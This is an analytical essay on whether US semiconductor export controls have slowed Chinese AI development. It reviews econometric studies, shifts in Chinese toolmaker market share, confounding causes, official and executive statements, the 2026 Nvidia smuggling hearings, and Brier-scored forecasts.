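Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index since 2023. That average is consistent with controls that have had no effect and with controls that have stopped China from catching up. Both explanations would remain possible even if the lag was seven months in both 2023 and 2026.

| What the controls did | Lag in 2026 without them | Effect of the controls | Lag in 2026 |
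|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | None | 7 months |
| Cancelled a catch-up | 1 month | Added 6 months | 7 months |
| Backfired | 10 months | Removed 3 months | 7 months |

In the third case, American companies would have pulled ahead without the controls by outspending their Chinese rivals, but the chip shortage pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. The steady lag is equally likely under each of these histories, so it cannot help an analyst choose between them. In Zlotnick's terms, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

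A more precise measurement of the lag would not help much either. The earlier formula for turning a compute gap into a lag assumes that effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. It gives a lag of about five months for the actual ratio of 4.9, about four for the unrevised 2022 rules, and five to six and a half for full enforcement. These figures are rough because they assume that training runs grow in proportion to total compute. But the baselines differ by only a month or two, while estimates of DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag range from two to eight months, depending on the test.

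### Chinese importers after the 2007 controls

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of how Chinese firms respond to American controls, examines a June 2007 rule. In that rule, BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but after public comments and a review BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. The study uses the 18 dropped categories as a comparison group.

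The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change after 2007 at firms that had imported only the dropped goods from the change at firms that had imported controlled ones. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the global financial crisis, cancels out.

| Outcome | Effect on firms that had imported controlled goods |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
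| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |

The firms could not replace most of the lost goods by buying from other countries, and they increased their research. Private firms accounted for most of the increase. Sales fell by 3.4% and capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms, so the extra research did not fully make up for the lost goods.

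BIS considered military use, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when it chose the 18 categories to drop, so the choice was not random. To account for this, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar one. The effects on patents remained, but the effect on R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method gave effects of similar size, but fewer were significant, probably because its sample was much smaller.

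The most striking result is a 361% rise in related patent applications by Chinese companies that supplied controlled goods to the affected firms, though this was only an increase from about 0.02 per firm per year to about 0.09. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers had to identify suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014. Those records would include a company that had become a successful supplier since 2007 but might omit one that had tried and failed.

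Liu and colleagues' study is good evidence that controls can lead firms to do more research, but it is of little use for judging frontier AI. All Chinese AI developers face the same chip rules, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Patents also measure research effort, and firms can file more of them without finding a substitute for the chips they can't buy. The study leaves open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology, which anyone arguing that the controls backfired would need to show.

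### Firms on the Entity List

BIS usually refuses licences for sales to companies on the Entity List. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024. They compared each firm's finances, before and after listing, with those of similar firms not on the list at the time.

Albertson and colleagues found that listing by BIS reduced firms' revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. They found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which measures a firm's ability to meet its debts. They conclude that listing shrinks firms but does not usually put them out of business.

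The conclusion about survival is weak because the sample includes only firms that reported at least three years of data after listing, so any that collapsed sooner are missing. The revenue figure could understate the loss because it leaves out those firms, or overstate it because it may count as lost some business that a firm moved to an unlisted affiliate. The data cannot show such moves.

Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed firms file more patents and have higher R&D intensity, usually measured as R&D spending divided by sales. Intensity can rise without any increase in research. If sales fall by 58% and R&D spending stays the same, intensity more than doubles.

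These results do not transfer easily to AI. The average listed firm in the sample had about 640 employees and annual revenue of about 700 million yuan, making it far smaller than Huawei or Alibaba. Listing also affects one company at a time. An unlisted Chinese rival may gain the customers a listed firm loses, so the listed firm's loss is not necessarily a loss for China. The chip rules apply to the whole country, so there is no unaffected Chinese rival to take over the work.

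### American suppliers and chip companies

Controls also impose costs on the country that uses them. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, studied 156 American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or a similar list. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value and about $130 billion in total. Compared with similar exporters, their revenue fell 8.6% and their employment 7.1%. Their investment did not clearly change.

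The suppliers also cut ties with unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods. The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese firms, by contrast, formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

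CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no such damage to research at chip companies. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, used the earnings calls of 30 American and allied companies to decide which ones the controls had affected. The affected companies spent 68% more on R&D in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. Both groups had increased their spending by about 30% after BIS listed Huawei in 2019.

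Schumacher's first explanation for the continued investment is the AI boom. The 2022 rules covered the chips that were about to sell best, so the affected companies had more money to spend on research whatever the rules did. The choice of companies may also have skewed the result, because Schumacher used the members of a share index as of September 2024, and an index of leading companies tends to leave out those that have done badly. The study is good evidence that affected companies kept investing, but it cannot show how much more they would have invested with unrestricted sales to China. Patents take 18 months to appear, so they were not yet available for the 2022 rules. Those filed in the two years after the rules should all have been public since April 2026, so someone could now repeat the comparison using patents.

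The two studies are compatible because the New York Fed paper covers suppliers in all industries and mostly measures the effect of lists that predate the chip rules, while Schumacher studied an industry during a boom. CEPA, a US think tank, went too far in 2024 when it used the New York Fed paper and a study of controls from 2007 to 2019 to suggest that the crackdown on advanced chips was backfiring. Most of that evidence predates the October 2022 rules.

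One drawback, the shift of American toolmakers' production abroad, is easier to attribute to the controls. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, compared the companies' sales to China with tool exports to China from the United States. The ratio rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, which means the companies were increasingly supplying China from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that covered only shipments from the United States.

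### A comparison within AI

Of these studies, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to examining AI development. It counts how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub made their own copies of language-model projects around major US policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. It also finds that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute.

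American developers are a useful comparison group because the same news about AI reaches both countries. But the difference is only about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks, and policy events often fall close to other events that could have affected the two countries differently. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it did not offer in China, weeks after the October 2022 rules. The Diffusion Framework came out in the same month as DeepSeek's R1. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association. Copying a project is also very different from training a leading model.

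### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics often argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Kumar's *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) makes this argument about AI hardware. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that China already had a reason, since Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the modern controls. Allen cites a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap's targets included 30% Chinese-made chipmaking tools for the 20–14 nanometre generations before 2025 and a Chinese EUV machine before 2030.

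The date the ambition began doesn't show whether the controls helped China achieve it. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, also writing for CSIS, argue that despite a decade of subsidies for Chinese tools, Chinese chipmakers preferred better foreign equipment until the controls made it an unreliable choice. On this account, the controls created the demand for Chinese tools that subsidies had not. The market share of Chinese toolmakers is the best test of that claim.

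| Period | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market |
|---|---|
| Before the tighter controls | 10–15% |
| 2023 | 9.6% (Allen) or 15% (Bernstein, a research firm) |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2025 | 35% |

The domestic share hardly moved in the first full year after the October 2022 rules, then more than doubled. Stockpiling probably explains some of the delay. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign tools before the next round of restrictions. The rush held down the domestic share in 2023, and its end pushed the share up. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, expected Chinese purchases to drop because customers were still struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

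Stockpiling cannot explain the whole increase, though. If Chinese toolmakers' sales had stayed flat, foreign toolmakers' sales to China would have had to fall by two thirds for the Chinese share to rise from 15% to 35%. But Shivakumar and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that many American toolmakers' sales to China were still growing. Chinese toolmakers must therefore have sold much more, although the two shares come from different sources and may not be fully comparable.

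There is also direct evidence that fear of controls changed what companies bought. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips in 2018.

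Allen accepts that the controls made China want its own tools more, but distinguishes this from being able to make them. R&D spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that the early controls increased demand for Chinese tools but still let their makers buy American parts and advice, much of which the 2022 rules then cut off. The data exclude Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no figures and may have responded most strongly.

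Allen also argues that China came to lead in industries with no controls. The United States never restricted the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers, who now also supply its Chinese competitors. These cases are good evidence against the idea that unrestricted sales keep China dependent, but weaker evidence about whether controls speed up China's development of its own technology, because Allen chose two industries in which China succeeded. Chipmaking tools were also mostly free of controls before 2018, yet Chinese companies had only a small share of that market.

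The two accounts mostly concern different kinds of chips. Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains probably come from tools for older chips, which American rules largely don't restrict. They say the 35% share beats China's target of 30%, but if they mean the target in the 2015 roadmap, it applied only to tools for the more advanced 20–14 nanometre generations. SMIC is still stuck at 7 nanometres for the chips that AI needs. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the critics' claim, that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese tools for older chips.

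Some critics expect the controls to fail later, as China removes American technology from its products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* cites a warning from CSIS researchers that this could make the controls "less effective as a longer-term barrier". Shivakumar and colleagues mention a report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. This is serious, but having a working machine is far from making chips in large numbers. Even if China were producing EUV machines by 2029, it would only be meeting a target it set in 2015. Evidence that the controls had sped China up would have to show that it succeeded earlier than it would have without them, and a target is a poor estimate of that date.

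### Other causes that can look like success or failure

At least four other causes affect the same measurements, and they do not all bias them in the same direction.

| Cause | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014, while American companies spend far more on AI | Subsidies can look like a response to the controls, and the AI spending gap can look like their success |
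| Talent | Former ASML engineers reportedly worked on the Shenzhen machine | Skills that people gained elsewhere can make the controls look useless |
| Stockpiling | Huawei's store of TSMC dies, and foreign tools that chipmakers bought early | The controls seem to have no effect until the stock runs out |
| Beijing's import limits | Most licensed H200s had to stay outside the mainland | A shortage that Beijing caused can look like the work of American controls |

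China's import limits make it especially hard to isolate the effect of US export controls in 2025 and 2026. By December 2025, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. A Chinese company might have lacked Nvidia chips in 2026 because of US export controls, Chinese import limits or both. Researchers can separate these causes only if they know which chips each company had a licence to buy and which it was allowed to import.

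### Methods that are easier to defend

A sudden rule change lets researchers compare outcomes before and after it. One example is the halt in H20 sales that began in April 2025. Chinese firms had been buying roughly 90,000 H20s a month, so they lost about 270,000 chips for every three months without sales. That is only about 40,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2% of ChinaTalk's total, and no test of model quality could detect the loss. For some kinds of inference, however, the missing H20s could have done the work of about 320,000 H100s. A study of the halt should therefore look at prices, speed and usage limits, and compare companies that depended on new H20s with those that already had plenty of chips.

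China's token use more than tripled between June and December 2025, but the interruption may still have done harm. A ban on new sales leaves the chips already in China running, and use might have grown even faster without the ban.

November 2026 will be harder to study, because Nvidia announced a halt to licensed shipments only two days before the rule on renting chips abroad took effect. Any slowdown in early 2027 could come from either.

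When the data are poor, a range that almost certainly contains the truth can be more useful than a best guess. ChinaTalk's estimate has a margin of error of a factor of ten, which would allow China to have more compute than the United States if taken literally. Sales figures rule that out. If the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and the United States had 70% of them, all other countries had only 6 million. Adding China's own chips gives a ceiling of about 7 million for Chinese firms, not counting any chips they rent in the United States. On these figures, the United States had at least twice as much compute as China, however many chips were smuggled. This bound depends on the 70% share, which is itself an estimate, but not on any guess about smuggling.

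Researchers can also trace a single effect of the controls step by step. For example, the Dutch government blocked the export of an EUV machine to SMIC in 2019, so SMIC has had to make advanced chips with older tools. This has kept it at 7 nanometres and held back Huawei's newest chips. Each step has its own evidence, so a critic has to say which one is wrong. Tracing shows the direction of the controls' effect, but not its size, because SMIC might have struggled to use the machine well even if it had received it.

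A forecast written down beforehand is useful even when it turns out wrong, if its author gave the reasoning. In December 2025, IFP expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s, partly because Beijing had not restricted them. Beijing then restricted them, and few arrived. IFP also predicted that sales would not stop China from promoting its own chips, which has held up so far. FDD had written in September that Beijing would not let Washington turn access to American chips into leverage, which fits what happened with the H200. FDD also expected Chinese firms to stockpile American parts if the controls were relaxed, but most of the H200s they were licensed to buy stayed outside the mainland.

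The CFR forecast for Huawei will be a clearer test because it includes numbers and dates. If Huawei's output grows as a share of Nvidia's through 2027 instead of shrinking, McGuire's case that China cannot close the gap will be seriously weakened, regardless of later explanations.

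## How officials, companies and critics read the same events

Most people who judge the chip controls in public have a stake in the answer. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. American officials defend their own rules and criticize their predecessors'. Chinese diplomats want the controls lifted, so they have a reason to call them useless. Chinese AI executives have conflicting incentives, because complaining of a shortage may help them get chips, but it also worries investors and contradicts Beijing's message of self-reliance.

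Zlotnick's rule applies to statements as well as troop movements. If a speaker would have said the same thing whether the controls were working or failing, the statement should not change the estimated odds that they are failing. A statement is stronger evidence if making it harms the speaker's interests, or if the speaker said in advance what would change their verdict.

### Huawei's phone chip, 2023

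In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made with 7-nanometre technology. That was well past the limit in the October 2022 rules on chipmaking tools, so the chip looked like a clear failure of the controls.

Raimondo told a House committee in September that the news had upset her, but that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". In April 2024, she said on CBS's 60 Minutes that the phone showed the controls were working, because its chip was years behind American ones. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, argued that sanctions would not stop China and would only strengthen its resolve to develop its own technology. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also saw a failure, but wanted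 Washington to respond by cutting off Huawei and SMIC completely.

Raimondo's first defence, about the quantity of chips SMIC could make, failed when Huawei went on to sell millions of phones containing them. Her second, about the chips' quality, has held up better. TSMC began mass production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind in 2023. SMIC is still on that generation, which is now eight years old.

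### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Days after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such models made export controls "even more existentially important". He expected the most powerful AI systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips. DeepSeek had tens of thousands, and he argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions.

At his confirmation hearing to be President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found ways around the rules. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, said the episode should teach the United States that technological restrictions do not work.

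Only Amodei gave a number that someone could check later. Taken literally, it counts against the controls, because ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms had access to 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. But more than a third of that was rented abroad, and no Chinese developer is known to have had a million chips of its own. Amodei did not say whether rented chips counted, or whether the threshold applied to the whole country or to one company.

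### The H20 ban and its reversal, 2025

In May 2025, a month after Washington stopped sales of the H20, Jensen Huang said at the Computex trade show in Taipei that export control "was a failure" (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). Nvidia was then writing off its unsold H20s, and Huang also praised the end of the Diffusion Framework as "a great reversal of a wrong policy". By failure he meant lost American sales and stronger Chinese rivals, not smuggling, as he denied that month that any chips had leaked into China.

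Huang told Chinese state television in July that China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs' *Jensen Huang's interview* (2025). That claim supports his argument that the controls are futile but weakens the idea that selling chips gives Washington leverage.

Explaining why the administration had allowed the H20 again, Lutnick told CNBC in July that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican who now chairs the Select Committee, objected that the chips would help China train models for its military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, signed a letter calling the decision a "strategic misstep". In a statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the following January, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*,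 Pottinger (2026) described an arms race in which the size of the American lead is what counts.

The administration's documents supported both sides. About a week after it promised the H20 licences, it published an AI plan that called denying compute to foreign adversaries a matter of national security. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, opened his testimony at the January hearing with that passage, then said he had copied it word for word. BIS's rule allowing H200 sales took effect the day after the hearing.

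In December 2026, White House spokesman Matthew Middleton called the administration "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American innovators (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His claim can't show which policy worked, because it fits the ban, the reversal and the H200 rule equally well. Neither the H20 nor the H200 was Nvidia's best chip when the government allowed its sale.

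Lutnick's reason is easier to test, and the results so far are poor. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then held about 600,000 H200s outside the mainland. The smuggling trade suggests that Chinese developers may still prefer Nvidia's chips, but their government has not let them become dependent on legal sales.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Chinese officials welcomed Moonshot's K3 as evidence of home-grown innovation, but Li (2026) found in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced. Their doubts are more informative than the officials' praise because they go against the national message, although some of the doubters may compete with Moonshot.

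In Washington, officials blamed theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over "industrial-scale distillation attacks", and Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and said it had probably used Nvidia chips (Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)). If they are right, Kimi K3 does not show that Chinese developers can do without American technology. But the use of Nvidia chips is poor evidence of a violation. According to James's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (2026), Moonshot's own disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed second supplier. If Nvidia designed those chips to comply with the export rules, the weakness was in the rules.

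Independent analysts also disagreed. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported predictions that K3 could narrow the American lead to weeks. A day later, Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, reported that analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising despite new doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending. Both predictions could be right, since a strong model attracts users and serving them takes chips.

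### What Chinese executives say about the shortage

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips in both good and bad years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This was six months before R1, when DeepSeek had no well-known failure to explain. The same year, Moonshot turned away business customers because it lacked compute, according to *KIMI之殇* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

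The most detailed complaints came in January 2026 at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers had ten to a hundred times more compute than Chinese ones (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%, and called even that highly optimistic. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening.

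Lin's lower figure, a tenfold gap, is plausible for a large Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e in 2025, so a tenth would be 170,000. A hundredth would be 17,000, which seems far too low for all of Alibaba, although the Qwen team may have had only a small part of Alibaba's chips. A larger gap fits start-ups better, since OpenAI's research compute budget was 23 to 35 times those of Z.ai and MiniMax.

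American executives also complain about chip shortages. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips used for AI. The Chinese statements are therefore useful mainly where they compare the two countries or distinguish a lack of chips from a lack of money. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, made the second distinction in December 2026 when she explained why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on (Leong 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*).

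Moonshot's behaviour after it raised money partly supports her. It released K3.1 Pro on 24 October, three months after K3, and subscribers on the 199-yuan and 699-yuan monthly plans soon complained that they were running out of quota. A developer who tested two accounts with 49 requests calculated that the old plan had been worth 1.94 times as much as the new one, measured at Moonshot's per-token prices.

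But Moonshot also cut those prices by about a third, from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 for output. If the developer valued each plan at its own model's prices, the number of tokens in a subscription fell by only about a quarter. A company very short of chips would not normally cut its prices unless the new model cost less to run. The episode is consistent with a shortage, but it is weaker evidence of one than the complaints suggested.

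### The smuggling hearings, December 2026

"There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told reporters in May 2025, adding that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack (Geraghty (2026), in *All the Claims from Jensen Huang and Nvidia That Don't Add Up*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he later testified he had known since 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, then a major customer, was diverting chips. An investigation does not prove diversion, but "no evidence" was a strong claim to make while one was under way. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after his statement.

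Two House committees questioned Huang under oath on 1 December 2026. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but he would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement. He also did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026)). The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in a transcript of more than 250 pages (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026)). In an excerpt the chairmen published, Huang accepted the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026)).

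Huang's position on Megaspeed shifted within two days. In his prepared remarks for the House, quoted in *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), he stated that as far as he knew the company "did not divert chips to China". In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he wrote only that he "did not believe" the company was diverting chips, and that recent media reports had raised more questions.

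When the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips, Huang went further, saying that, "regretfully", he did believe computers were "being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips leak out along the way. When Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, pressed him on an earlier assurance about Megaspeed's chips, he replied, "I made statements that were truthful" (Rupar, 2026).

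The admission carries some weight because it went against Nvidia's interest. But it added little, because a defendant in the Supermicro case had already pleaded guilty in October and Huang did not say how many chips were smuggled. He would probably have had to concede the point whether the number was 100,000 or a million, so the admission does not help in choosing between the low and high estimates.

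Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNN in November that China appeared to have obtained Nvidia's best chips. His statement is not independent confirmation, because he was relying on the facts alleged in the Supermicro indictment. He also said incorrectly that prosecutors had indicted a company, when they had charged three people. More usefully, CNN found that at least six blacklisted Chinese universities have said they bought restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least three of them belong to a group with close ties to the military. Huang testified that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips.

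According to Nvidia, Huang made its compliance with the law clear at the hearing. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Both statements could be true even if the controls were failing badly, because a seller can obey every rule and still lose track of its chips. Huang came close to making this argument himself. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that the end users were "not my customers". He also wrote in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

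Scott saw the same facts as a failure that needed fixing. He cited smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren blamed the Trump administration for not using the tools it had to stop the trade. She also alleged that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, a charge that covers lawful sales as well as smuggling.

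In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects the assumption that Scott and Warren share. He complains that the scandal has crowded out the question of whether the controls achieve their aims. In his view, they cannot work without covering ever more of the digital economy, and they push Chinese firms towards local suppliers. The first claim fits the record well, since the rules began with chips and tools and now reach parent companies, memory and rented computing. The evidence for the second is weaker. Mueller cites a $47 billion Chinese chip fund from 2024, but Beijing set up the first such fund in 2014, before the controls.

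Nanos and colleagues, analysts who track the chips, consider past smuggling undeniable but expect conditions to change because suppliers and lenders are now pulling back from anything connected to China. Lutnick is due before the Banking Committee on 17 December, and an official count of diverted chips would be more useful than another admission that diversion happens.

### What each speaker had committed to

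The last column gives a judgement of whether the speaker could have reached the same conclusion if events had gone the other way.

| Speaker and event | Aim and baseline | Test named beforehand | Would the opposite event have fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondo on Huawei's chip: working | A lead in chips, compared with American chips of the day | Production at scale, which she later dropped | Yes, a worse chip would also have shown success |
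| Mao on Huawei's chip: failing | Stopping Chinese progress altogether, compared with no progress | None | Probably, since a weak chip would have shown the need for self-reliance |
| Amodei on R1: needed more than ever | A large lead, compared with free access to chips | In part: China must not get millions of chips | Yes, a weak R1 would have shown the shortage hurting |
| Fu on R1: failing | Stopping Chinese progress altogether, compared with no progress | None | Not directly, though China would still have opposed the controls |
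| Lutnick on the H20: sales serve American interests | Dependence, compared with a China that buys from Huawei | Implied: Chinese firms keep buying | No, a Chinese refusal counts against it |
| Huang on the H20: failing | American technology worldwide, compared with free sales | None | Yes, a weak Huawei would have meant a market lost for nothing |
| Kratsios on K3: owed to American technology | A lead, compared with a China that cannot copy | None | Yes, a weak K3 would have shown the controls working |
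| Scott on smuggling: failing | No advanced chips in China, compared with full enforcement | Implied: any chip that arrives | No, a clean record would have counted as success |
| Mueller on smuggling: failing | American technology leadership, compared with open trade | None | Yes, the argument about Chinese suppliers does not depend on smuggling |

Scott and Lutnick took the biggest risks of being wrong, but neither gave a number. No set of controls could meet Scott's standard, because a few chips will always get through.

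### Forecasts that can be scored

A Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, 2023: 20% chance that smuggling passes 25,000 chips in 2025 | At least 110,000 chips, by the low end of Epoch AI's range | Wrong side, Brier score 0.64 |
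| RAND, April 2025: Chinese models will probably match American ones that year | A 6-point gap on Epoch AI's index in January 2026 | Missed on that index |
| Epoch AI, 2025: China is not about to leap ahead on compute | About five times as much American compute at the end of 2025 | Right |
| Huang, November 2025: China "is going to win the AI race" | No date or measure | Cannot be scored |
| Lin, January 2026: at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company overtakes the leaders in three to five years | Runs until 2029 to 2031 | Open |
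| SemiAnalysis, July 2026: Chinese labs are too short of compute to "truly reach the frontier" | Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on one index, five months on another, and far behind on cyber | Right on the harder tests, doubtful on everyday work |

Grunewald and Aird's forecast scored worst, but it is the most useful in the table because they gave a quantity, a year and a probability, so anyone can see how far off they were. Their 20% estimate assumed that the United States would take no new measures. The measures it did take should have made large-scale smuggling less likely, so the score understates their error.

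SemiAnalysis's judgement days before K3 is hard to assess because the firm did not define the frontier. Dylan Patel's later explanation, that a talented team had made up for much of the shortage, suggests that K3 was better than he expected. If the firm had predicted that no Chinese model would come within three months of the best American one on Epoch's index, it would have been right about K3.

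The firm's record on chip production is also mixed. In 2025, SemiAnalysis projected that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and concluded that China was on track to be "more than capable" of supplying a large domestic demand for compute dies. In November 2026, SMIC was running almost at full capacity and some buyers were waiting more than a year, so supply has not caught up with demand. But the forecast covered only dies, and SemiAnalysis had separately identified memory as the limit on finished chips.

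Less than a day after saying that China would win the AI race, Huang issued a statement that it was "nanoseconds behind" and that America must win by racing ahead (Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate* (2025)). Both statements support selling more Nvidia chips abroad, and neither gives a date by which it could be proved wrong.
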